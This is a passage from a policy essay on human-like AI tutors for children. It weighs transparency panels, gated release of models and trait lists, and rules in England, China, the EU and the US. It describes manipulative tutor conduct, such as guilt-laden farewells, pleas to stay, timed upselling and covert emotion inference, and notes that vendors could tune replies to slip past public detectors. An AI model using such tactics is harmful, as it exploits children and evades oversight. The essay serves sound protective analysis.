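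**The vendor writes the panel and can leave out the entry that matters.** I think this is the most serious objection. An incomplete panel could be worse than none if displays raise trust regardless of what they contain. A fixed list of entries, with "none" as a permitted answer, would help because a missing sponsor line would be conspicuous and a false one would be a provable lie. Someone would still have to compare the entries with the software and its logs, because otherwise users would have only the vendor's word that the panel is accurate.

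**Other people can see the screen.** A classmate at the next desk can read "frustration 0.7" as easily as the student can. One of Chen and colleagues' participants imagined a boy whose friends tease him for being like a girl, and who then sees a chatbot classify him as female. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* treats the choice of whether students, teachers or parents get access as a separate design decision. Sensitive entries could stay hidden until the student asks for them, and parents could see the vendor's settings without seeing every recorded mood.

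Hiding an entry such as the 0.7 from the screen doesn't delete it from the software, though. If a vendor thinks an inference is too embarrassing to show the student it describes, that is a good reason to ask why the tutor makes it. Signs of abuse are an exception, since displaying a warning on a shared family computer could put the child in danger.

**A tutor that is open about being a machine may teach less well.** Babel and colleagues acknowledge this doubt, and there is some reason to expect that students would feel less close to such a tutor. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people told a chatbot more about themselves, and felt better supported, when they believed it was a person. The students who used the same tutor labeled as "human" and as "AI" also tended to feel more connected to the "human" one, but they felt equally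 competent with both.

Neither experiment measured learning, and it is partly a benefit if students confide less in a tutor. Unlike a reminder, a panel can sit in a corner of the screen, showing the goal and the sales setting, while the tutor keeps encouraging the student with fractions. A school could test whether the panel reduces learning by giving it to half its classes and comparing all the classes' results a month later. If the children with the panel had learned less, the school could remove it from their screens and keep it on their parents' screens.

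## Gated release of models, data and trait lists

Gated release acts before a tutor is built, by limiting who can get the models, data and trait lists used to build it, whereas a panel beside a tutor can only describe an existing product. Xiao and colleagues suggested gated release in the same paper in which they published their full taxonomy, but they did not say what should be restricted or who should decide who gets access.

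### Staged release and structured access

The idea of gated release grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI released the rest over nine months, after finding little evidence of misuse. In the meantime, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), they wanted to show that holding the model back was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same.

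*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available to other companies' software through an online connection (an API), downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders can study a more open system more easily, but the developer has less control over it. A staged plan can also fail, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion (the numbers the model learned in training) leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

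Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should let people use a model in limited ways without giving them a copy of it. Withholding part of the information works badly for technical know-how, because people who know enough to do good with it usually know enough to do harm. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

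Under structured access, the developer controls both how people use the model and whether they can modify or copy it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. It approved applications one by one and wanted to exclude open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot limited to maths questions would probably be acceptable. A maths tutor would presumably have passed. But a tutor that teaches only maths can still plead with a child not to log off, and a check on the subject alone would miss this. The model's developer would also have to review the tutor's instructions and a sample of its conversations.

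### What could go behind a gate

| Item | Who could check applicants | What the holder can enforce | After a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait taxonomy | The researchers or their publisher | Almost nothing once someone has read it | Readers can retell it from memory |
| Tutoring dialogues | The school or research institute that holds them, with its ethics board | Named users, deletion dates, or analysis only on the holder's computers | Copies persist, and students can't take back what they said |
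| Persona prompts | The developer | Secrecy, if the prompt stays on the developer's server | Anyone can paste them into another model |
| Fine-tuned weights | The developer or a site that hosts models | Identity checks before the download, and little afterwards | Copies go on working, and users can remove safeguards |
| Hosted service | The company that runs the model | Permitted uses, usage limits, monitoring and loss of access | The company can close a misused account, but stolen weights are beyond its reach |

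Only a hosted service gives the holder much control after release. If a tutoring company begins using the model to pressure students, the host can notice and end the company's access. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers who publish a model's weights, or lose them in a leak, can't shut down systems that other people build with those weights.

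Shevlane lists ways to build some control into a downloadable model: software keys that expire, weights that work only with a secret code, and models built so that any attempt to retrain them ruins their performance. But a determined user has the file and unlimited time, and Shevlane calls this kind of control "an uphill struggle". Solaiman also considers gates on downloads unreliable, because approved users can share a password or send the file to a colleague. Such gates still deter some people, which may be enough against a company that wants a quick way to raise its usage figures and has little interest in stealing software.

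Who controls access affects what the public learns, because a researcher who depends on a vendor for access may be afraid to publish unflattering results about its tutor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly to remove that fear. A board for tutors could include teachers and children's advocates, who would probably ask different questions than a vendor's lawyers would.

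### What education researchers release now

Education researchers already restrict some of what they produce, mainly to protect the people in the data. Rooein and colleagues published their taxonomy of teaching strategies for different personalities, their tutor's prompts and the simulated dialogues. They kept the chat logs of 110 Italian students private, apart from anonymised examples, because the organisation that supplied the logs required this.

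Restricting access to the simulated dialogues would have achieved very little. The team generated all 1,920 of them with Google's Gemini and spent about $12 on Gemini in total. Anyone with the printed prompts could produce a similar set in an afternoon or two. The real logs cannot be recreated this way, and they came with each student's personality test results.

*EduPersona* (2025), a benchmark for software that imitates students, similarly promises to publish its code, annotation guidelines and trained models, but not the original classroom recordings, which belong to other people. According to its ethics statement, the work "introduces no new ethical risks", partly because its personality profiles contain no demographic or sensitive attributes. Leaving out those attributes addresses only one risk, because a tutor that knows which students are anxious can pressure them without knowing their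 age or ethnicity.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strict privacy regulation and the cost of labelling severely limit access to student responses and chat logs, so researchers increasingly generate artificial ones. This protects children, but researchers then test tutors on simulated students, who may be more patient or predictable than real ones.

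For the farewell study, De Freitas and colleagues put their materials, data and analysis code on GitHub but withheld the conversations between participants and the chatbot, citing restrictions from their ethics board. Outsiders can rerun the statistics but can't read the conversations to check the researchers' coding, such as which replies they counted as polite.

Restricting access to the transcripts does almost nothing to stop a company from copying the tactics, because the paper prints the wording of the manipulative farewells and how long each one kept people talking. A company would learn more from the transcripts, such as how people phrase a second attempt to leave, but it could start without them. The ethics board's job was to protect the participants, who had not agreed to let strangers read their chats. That job did not include preventing future manipulation of other people.

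### How much a trait list adds

A taxonomy helps someone who wants to misuse it only if it supplies something that marketing research, companion apps and a capable general-purpose model do not. Few people who worry about a release have offered evidence on whether it provides this added help, known as marginal uplift. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes six steps for assessing it: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how easily people could defend against that risk, and stating the remaining uncertainty. The steps were developed for downloadable models but also suit a taxonomy. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of models still do not systematically compare them with what was already available.

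Suppose a tutoring company with three developers wants anxious teenagers to stay online longer. The risk is already considerable because the developers can download a companion app, type "goodbye" and copy the reply. The defences are modest. If the company uses a hosted model, the provider might object. A school might also test the product, and customers might complain.

The list could still help these developers because it gathers scattered findings about one vulnerable group and turns them into settings. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) collects design settings for users aged 13 to 18, including persona, style of validation, reminders and memory. To show who responds most, it cites research in which more relational chatbots appealed especially to teenagers with more stress and poorer relationships with family and friends. It also cites a British survey in which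 35% of children aged 9 to 17, and 50% of vulnerable children, said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. Neugnot-Cerioli wrote the report to protect teenagers, but a company could use it to identify its best customers. If the company also scored its tutor's replies with a public benchmark, it would have a target and a way to measure progress without hiring a psychologist.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases of open models can greatly increase total risk even if each one looks acceptable by itself. If each of ten publications cut the remaining work of building a manipulative tutor by 10%, none would seem important, but together they would cut it by about 65%. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

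Most of what these lists contain, however, was public before anyone compiled it. Rooein and colleagues took their strategies from published research on learning, and Xiao and colleagues drew theirs from earlier work on robots and software. A general-purpose model can summarise the same literature. Most teachers probably already know some of it, such as that anxious students like reassurance.

Large companies have even less to gain from the published version. Neugnot-Cerioli's project began with questions that AI companies' product teams were asking, and staff from OpenAI and Google joined a later discussion of it in Paris. Restricting access to the report would have kept it from parents and small firms, while the companies with the most users already knew what was in it.

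In the experiment with hidden objectives, chatbots given only the objective steered people about as well as chatbots also given explicit psychological strategies. This also suggests that a list of tactics would provide little uplift, since a model may be able to work out the tactics from its goal. The participants were adults, though, so a list specific to teenagers might add more.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a trait list helps developers build a manipulative tutor. Researchers could ask 60 small teams of developers to write instructions for a tutor that keeps adults talking after they say goodbye. All the teams would have a search engine and a general-purpose model, and half would also have the list. The researchers would compare how much longer the tutors kept adults talking and how many hours the teams worked. The list might plausibly save a day's reading but make almost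 no difference to that extra time.

### Attackers and defenders

A list that helps people who would misuse it may still be worth publishing if it helps other people more. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they are able to use it. It also depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it would be to spread.

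Publication most helps people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A large tutoring company is above this zone, since it can run experiments on its own students. A scammer who can't write a working prompt is below it. The three-person company is probably inside it, along with most regulators, school technology officers and parents' groups.

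Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to everyone within weeks. Many AI systems exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other. A human-like tutor could similarly exploit children's habit of answering politely when a teacher speaks, which nobody would want to remove.

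Unlike that telephone call, a tutor can be made safer without changing the child. A school can require the vendor to remove guilt-inducing language from the tutor's farewells, and the vendor can do so for every student at once. The school first has to notice this language and describe it precisely enough to put in a contract, and a published trait list helps with both.

The usual distribution of knowledge is also reversed. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, the defender is Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could probably discover a new form of misuse before attackers did. With tutors, the company that has the researchers and the logs may be the one applying the pressure, while the defenders are teachers with a few minutes between lessons. Teachers would gain much more from a free trait list than the company would.

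Defenders have begun to use these lists. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) used three of the four cue types from Xiao and colleagues' taxonomy to find humanising signals in chatbots' replies to moral questions. Karami and colleagues call for software that automatically detects the behaviours on their list. Neither project involved tutors, but a school could check a vendor's transcripts in the same way. Researchers could test how much a list helps by giving 100 teachers the same tutoring conversations, giving half of them the list as well, and counting how many manipulative replies each group finds.

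Publishing the exact test is riskier than publishing the list. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduces Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, and reports that articles which got past its detector were harder for the detector to recognise unless it could train on many new examples. A vendor could likewise run its tutor's farewells through a public test and keep the guilt appeals that the test misses. An auditor could avoid this by publishing the categories but keeping some test conversations secret and changing them each year.

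### Models that anyone can download

Gates on hosted models matter less if a company can download a model that does the same job. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* explains that developers can't recall published weights and, by default, don't see how people use them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between downloadable and closed models has narrowed considerably. In August 2025, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

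Emotional pressure probably requires a much less capable model than biology does. The chatbot in the farewell experiments ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old, and its most effective line was a single sentence. A company that lost access to every hosted model could therefore keep pressuring students with a free one, though that model might teach algebra less well.

A downloaded model can still be expensive to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 before the servers. Much smaller models could run on a personal computer. The figures date from early 2025, but a hobbyist who downloads a model still lacks the hardware that lets a company serve thousands of pupils.

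The same openness helps some of the people who want to protect students. A school that runs a model on its own machines can keep pupils' conversations on the premises, and a vendor's update won't change the model overnight. If every model were gated, researchers would find it much harder to develop the displays and probes that might expose a manipulative tutor, unless a host agreed to run the analysis for them.

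### Who pays for a gate

An application form that takes a large company's lawyer an hour may end the project for a village school or a doctoral student. Solaiman notes that researchers tend to share access within their own circles, so gating can also favour people who already know the right colleagues. The only person studying how AI tutors treat children in a less widely spoken language may be an independent researcher with neither the contacts nor the money to get access.

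Gated release also burdens the small developers who run it. Shevlane acknowledges that running a controlled online service may be too much for an academic laboratory, and suggests a shared platform that would host many groups' models and employ experts to decide who can use what. For tutors, a university or an education ministry could run such a platform. It would need to decide on requests quickly, because a school that waits a term for permission will probably buy whatever tutor is already on the market.

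Gating also lets the companies that own the models decide who gets access, and those companies may profit from longer sessions. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies can set the rules for access, and that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily spread power. An employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss. Similarly, a pupil can't use a free emotion detector to monitor the head teacher, so releasing the detector mostly gives schools and vendors another way to watch pupils. This argument is much weaker for a trait list, which a pupil's parents can read and use.

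### Licences, ethics statements and audits

A licence takes less work to run than a gate and lets honest users start at once. It could forbid using a dataset to prolong children's sessions or sell children upgrades. But the owner would have to discover any breach, and the evidence would be in a vendor's private instructions. The licence's wording also has to match the owner's intention. Rooein and colleagues ask that their dialogues be used only for academic purposes, but the MIT licence on them allows commercial use, so a company could reasonably claim to have permission.

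Ethics statements aren't binding, but they can help reviewers and schools know what to look for if they describe a specific misuse. Xiao and colleagues do this in a sentence or two when they warn about manipulative and surveillance systems. Readers have nothing to check if a statement just says that a project has no new risks.

Luo and colleagues propose stronger disclosure for software that simulates people. Its developers would publish and regularly update reports on who built it, whom they consulted, how they tested it and how others have used it. Luo and colleagues also want someone other than the party that commissioned the software to control the testing. A tutoring company could publish the same kind of report, including the farewell messages it tested and the measure it used to choose between them.

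Audits have a large advantage over all of these because they examine what the tutor does to students, whether the vendor learned its tactics from a taxonomy, a companion app or its own experiments. Restricting access to a taxonomy would affect only the vendors who needed to read it. But an audit comes after the product exists and covers only the version the auditor saw. If the vendor later changes the tutor's instructions, someone has to check it again.

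### The strongest candidate for a gate

Of the five items, real tutoring dialogues are the most worth gating, especially when the file also holds students' personality scores or a record of which messages kept them online. Someone planning misuse would gain much more from such a file than from a trait list, because it shows how particular children respond to particular words and can't be recreated with a general-purpose model or $12 of computing. A leak would also harm those children directly, even if nobody built anything from the data.

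Model weights are the second priority for gating, but only when the model has been trained on such dialogues or to prolong sessions. An ordinary tutoring model adds little to the free models already available. Gating persona prompts doesn't justify much effort because they are so easy to rewrite. The taxonomies should stay public because the people with the least access to other evidence need them most.

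Restricting access to dialogues can also preserve much of their research value. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send an analysis tool to a model's developer, who would run it and return the results. A school or university could do the same with its logs, so that a researcher could learn, without reading the conversations, how often a tutor discouraged students from leaving.

The holder would still have to check the results before sending them out. Rooein and colleagues sorted their 110 students into 32 personality profiles. The most common profile covered about 14 students, but several covered only one or two. An average for one of those small profiles would describe just one or two teenagers, and a classmate or teacher might well guess who they were. The holder could refuse to report on any group smaller than ten, which would protect the students, but researchers would then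 learn least about the most unusual ones.

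## Rules on human-like design, manipulation and monitoring

Laws and official standards can govern both the finished tutor and the materials that go into it. England, China, the European Union and the United States all have rules that affect human-like tutors, but they would treat the same product quite differently.

Suppose a company sells an AI maths tutor called Pip. It has a cartoon face and a warm voice, calls itself "I", and remembers that a pupil has fallen out with a friend. It estimates her frustration from what she types and how she sounds. It asks her to stay when she says goodbye and mentions the premium plan before tests. Her school uses Pip in lessons, and some parents have bought it for home use.

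### England's standards for suppliers

England has the most detailed rules for a product like Pip, though they have little legal force. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets product safety standards for suppliers to schools and colleges, and lists personal tutors as a covered product. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added sections on emotional development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026.

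Pip would not comply with most of the new sections. Suppliers should avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest a person, and should have the product write "this system generates suggestions" instead of "I think". Short role-play with a teaching purpose is an exception, so a French tutor could play a waiter for ten minutes if the screen clearly marked the start and end of the scene. The product should not prompt pupils to talk about personal matters, so Pip should not ask about the friend. It may remember what a pupil says only if this directly supports learning or monitoring requires it.

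The section on manipulation rules out guilt, fear, flattery and social pressure, such as telling a pupil that her peers have already finished. It also bars suppliers from using biased wording or layout to steer users towards paid options. Another section says a product should not change how it responds when a pupil tries to leave, or keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. The rule on leaving deals with goodbyes better than a ban on guilt would, because it also covers hooks such as "Before you go, there's a trick I haven't shown you".

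The department expects products not to use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", although most of its examples are of manipulation. This wording is too broad, and a cautious supplier might respond by removing useful encouragement.

A supplier doesn't break the law just by ignoring the standards. The Department for Education labels them guidance, and Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, calls them non-statutory. They matter mainly because a school can refuse to buy a product that fails them, or can make them a condition of its contract. Some of the same conduct may also break the binding data protection or online safety laws that the standards list. Families who buy Pip for home use get less help, since the standards cover products for educational settings and nobody checks the product on the family's behalf.

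How many products comply is unknown, but Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet. He points out that developers build them on general-purpose models tuned towards sycophancy and quick answers, so following the standards can mean working against those tendencies. He wants the government and students to have a larger role in deciding whether a tool is ready.

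### The argument over "I"

Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, justified the rules on human-like design by saying that children can come to trust and confide too much in a machine that mimics human social cues. She said this mattered most for younger pupils and those with special educational needs, Chantler-Hicks reports.

Hills and Henkel doubt that rules about wording deal with this danger, because the word "I" made little difference in experiments. They acknowledge the obvious objection that those experiments tested adults. A seven-year-old may take "I" more literally, and millions of pupils would be using these products while a government waited for trials with children.

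The reply is a fair defence of having some rule, but it supports this particular rule less well. Unlike the pronoun, a voice did make chatbots seem more human to adults, yet the standards don't list voice among the features to avoid. A supplier could remove every "I" from Pip's script, keep the warm voice, and cite the script as proof that it had acted.

Henkel helped build Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, so he has an interest in which rules apply. His team focused on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult. The English standards ask for similar things. Even if the pronoun rule had no effect, the rules on personal questions and on leaving would be worth having, and a supplier could not satisfy them as easily by editing a few words.

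### Watching for dependence

The department also wants suppliers to identify pupils who become attached to a tutor despite its rules against closeness. Several of those rules therefore come with a duty to monitor pupils for attachment.

| What the product should avoid | What it should track |
|---|---|
| Prompting pupils to talk about feelings or family | Whether pupils do so anyway |
| Prolonging sessions | Each pupil's time, and any reluctance to stop |
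| Cultivating a personal relationship | Repeated greetings and other signs of attachment |
| Storing personal information it doesn't need | Each pupil's level of personal and emotional engagement |

The product should summarise every pupil's engagement in reports for staff and highlight worrying cases. It should notify the school's designated safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection, of repeated disclosures or patterns that suggest dependence. The mental health section adds seven signs of distress, including negative emotional cues, sudden increases in night-time use, references to mental health conditions and repeated refusal to end a session.

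So a supplier that removes Pip's name and face still has to build software that estimates how attached each child is to the tutor. A tutor that only checked sums would not need to store those estimates.

Any detector of rare distress produces false alarms, and watching for several signs at once adds to them. Suppose that a pupil who is well has a 3% chance of showing each of the seven signs in a given term, and that the signs are independent. The chance of showing at least one is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%. In a school of 1,000 pupils, nearly all of them well, about 190 would show a sign each term despite being well. A sixth-former writing an essay on *Hamlet* at midnight could show two of the signs without being in trouble. Requiring a combination of signs would reduce false alarms, but would miss some distressed pupils who show only one.

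Under the standards, teachers should learn the level and nature of a pupil's personal engagement, but routine reports should not include what the pupil said. The product should store only the data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, use it only for those purposes, and restrict access to authorised staff.

The ban on other uses is the most valuable of these. It would stop the supplier from using a child's attachment to time sales offers, and stop a school from bringing the same report to a disciplinary meeting. But the ban only works if the supplier sorts its data by purpose, and a chat log serves both teaching and monitoring. Elsewhere the standards allow commercial use of personal data if the supplier confirms an appropriate lawful basis. A supplier could argue that it collected a message for teaching, so the ban didn't apply.

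The minimum-data rule is weaker than it seems because the amount of data a supplier needs depends on how much monitoring is required. If staff must receive a summary for every pupil, the minimum includes all those summaries. The rule still prevents suppliers from collecting data that the monitoring doesn't need.

Restricting access keeps the reports from classmates and advertisers, but not from a teacher who also marks the pupil's work and may write her references. Hiding the content helps only a little, because a teacher who knows the child can infer a good deal from "personal disclosures: high; subject: family".

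The standards don't set a deadline for suppliers to delete these reports or call for pupils to be able to read them. They refer suppliers to the data regulator's children's code, under which children should be clearly told if someone is monitoring them. Without that notice, a school that followed the standards would be profiling pupils almost covertly.

A narrower scheme could keep most of the protection. Apart from alerts about abuse or danger to life, the product could report only each pupil's total time, and produce an emotional report only once a trained person had a specific concern. Before release, the supplier could follow a few hundred volunteers to find out whether its design makes children dependent. The department's approach will catch some pupils attached to the tutor whom this scheme would miss, but it also keeps an emotional record on all the others.

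### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services are binding and took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists learning and education, customer service and work assistants among the excluded services.

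Article 2 excludes learning services from the Measures only if they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). So a company can't exempt Pip just by calling it educational. Pip is probably covered if it asks a pupil about her quarrel every week and comforts her, while a tutor that says "good try" and moves on to the next fraction probably isn't.

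Most human-like tutors would fall somewhere between these. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, treats the word "ongoing" as the key to the definition. On this reading, the definition covers long-term companionship but not a single exchange with a customer-service bot. A pupil who uses Pip twice a week for a year has an ongoing relationship with it, but only a few minutes of each session may be emotional. The Measures don't say how much emotional interaction is enough for a tutor to be covered.

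A more exact test was under discussion before the final text. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who belongs to the committee that writes China's technical standards on cybersecurity. Under it, an exchange counts as emotional interaction if at least two of three things are true:

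- the system is recognising the user's emotions;
- the results affect what it says;
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

A tutor that notices frustration and offers a hint meets the first two criteria. The version of AutoTutor that responded to boredom and confusion would have met them in 2008, though it didn't offer friendship. This test is too broad for tutors because it would treat a sensible change of pace the same as companionship. But it would be hard to evade, since a vendor can't easily deny having an emotion detector that its own code uses.

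董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also want clearer definitions that combine a general rule with listed examples. They criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and would add mental condition as a criterion. That would matter for a lonely 16-year-old, who is too old for some of the protections for younger children.

If Pip is covered, its vendor may not offer any minor a virtual relative, a virtual partner or a similar intimate relationship. The text doesn't specify whether a virtual best friend counts as such a relationship. Pupils under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and guardians must be able to see an overview of use, block characters and limit spending. The vendor must also make clear that the pupil is talking to an AI, remind her of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and assess the service's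 safety before launching it or adding human-like features.

Article 8 of the Measures prohibits psychological manipulation that induces users to make unreasonable decisions that damage their legitimate rights and interests. Manipulating a student into doing ten more minutes of algebra would rarely meet that description. The article also prohibits excessive flattery that induces dependence and harms the user's real relationships, and that harm might take months to appear.

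The rule on leaving is simpler and probably more useful. Under Article 19, when a user asks to exit through the on-screen window, by voice or with a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. No one has to prove that the user was harmed. Pip's plea to stay would break this rule if the pupil's "bye" counts as a request to exit, which the article leaves somewhat open. The rule doesn't cover a tutor that has no ongoing emotional interaction with pupils, even if it tries to keep them from leaving by mentioning a trick it hasn't shown them. Other Chinese rules on AI and personal data would still apply to that tutor.

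China also requires monitoring. Providers must identify users in danger while protecting their privacy, respond calmly to extreme emotion, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is clearly at risk. Singer and Sheehan report that the draft went further, requiring a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger's sudden appearance in a seemingly private chat could make things worse. The final text requires providers to assist the user and contact someone, but does not specify a takeover. In an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University said China has yet to settle how to balance such intervention with users' autonomy.

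Where no other law sets the penalty, companies that refuse to correct a violation, or commit a serious one, face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. A large tutoring company could easily pay this. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut the service down, and app stores must refuse or remove services that break the rules. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects the Measures to move companies away from maximising engagement. If they do, the risk of losing the app will probably be a bigger reason than the fines.

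### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI and puts heavier duties on others that it classifies as high-risk, but it has no rule about names or pronouns. The bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

Two of the bans concern manipulation. One covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and doesn't require deception. Both apply if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the vendor intended the distortion.

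The Act covers effects as well as aims, so it suits the case of a tutor that drifted into using guilt because the vendor selected for longer sessions. But it also requires significant harm, and one plea that keeps a child for another minute and a half is very unlikely to qualify. The Act's recitals accept that harms can accumulate, so a regulator might succeed with evidence that Pip had deprived children of sleep all year, or had talked families into plans they couldn't afford. The regulator would need the vendor's logs to show this. The plea itself is unacceptable under English guidance, but whether it breaks EU law depends mostly on its consequences.

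A more specific ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines place inferences from written text outside the ban. CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, and Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, interpret them the same way. The law firm Freshfields adds that typing patterns count as biometric data.

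Whether a school may use Pip's guess that a pupil is frustrated therefore depends on where the guess came from.

| Basis for the guess | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| The words she types | No |
| The rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| Her tone of voice | Yes |
| Her face on a webcam | Yes |
| A written transcript of her speech | Probably not |
| A long pause before she answers | Unclear |

These distinctions will be hard to apply in practice. A language model that processes sound directly may respond to a pupil's words and her unhappy tone together, with no separate emotion detector to switch off. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotion only as a secondary function. It also considers it unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting that a pupil is about to give up. Kupiec and Freshfields think the ban does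 cover intentions.

The exception for text is difficult to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. Kupiec argues that the ban rests mainly on the power institutions have over students, and would stand even if the technology became accurate. But a school has the same power over a pupil whether it analyses her face or her messages. Poor accuracy doesn't clearly justify treating text differently either, since AutoTutor's detector was wrong nearly half the time when it used conversation alone. The best defence of the exception is that a language-model tutor can hardly reply to "I'll only get it wrong" without inferring that the pupil is worried, so banning inference from text could ban such tutors altogether. A rule against storing or reporting the inferred mood would avoid that problem and address the part of the practice that most resembles surveillance.

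EU data protection law covers some of what the ban misses. It requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. Kupiec doubts that inferences about inner feelings can meet this standard, because nobody can verify them. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, although it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. A parent could use the same principles to challenge a file that says her daughter "gives up easily".

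A supplier that followed the English standards could break EU rules on inferring emotions from biometric data. A school would be doing this if its voice tutor looked for "negative emotional cues" in the way pupils sounded. The safety exception requires a concrete risk to life or health, and the medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing checks, such as Kupiec's example of a wellbeing dashboard for a class. The supplier could avoid the conflict by analysing only the transcript, but the tutor would then not detect distress in a child who says "I'm fine" while crying.

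Whether the ban applies also depends on who is in charge. It covers institutions from nurseries to universities, and the Dutch data protection authority includes online and distance learning. Kupiec treats the institution's authority over learners as the deciding factor. By that test, the ban would probably not cover the parents who bought Pip for home use, even though the software and the child are the same. Where the ban doesn't apply, emotion recognition from biometric data counts as high-risk.

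Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect the week before moved them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk uses in education include deciding access, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring students during tests, according to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A tutor that estimates mastery and uses it to choose the next lesson could well qualify, since the Act includes evaluations that steer the learning process. A pupil who started using Pip in September 2026 will be well into her next school year before its maker has to meet the high-risk duties.

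### Privacy law, state law and school bans in the United States

The United States splits regulation among federal privacy law, state laws on companion chatbots and local school districts. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Schools can often consent on parents' behalf if the data is used only for an educational purpose.

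The Federal Trade Commission amended its rule under this law in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule, which protects only children under 13, now counts biometric identifiers such as voiceprints as personal information. It requires separate consent for most disclosures to outsiders and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely. Pip's vendor would have to explain its recordings and eventually delete them. With consent, though, it could still estimate a nine-year-old's frustration, and the rule doesn't stop Pip from making the child feel guilty for saying goodbye.

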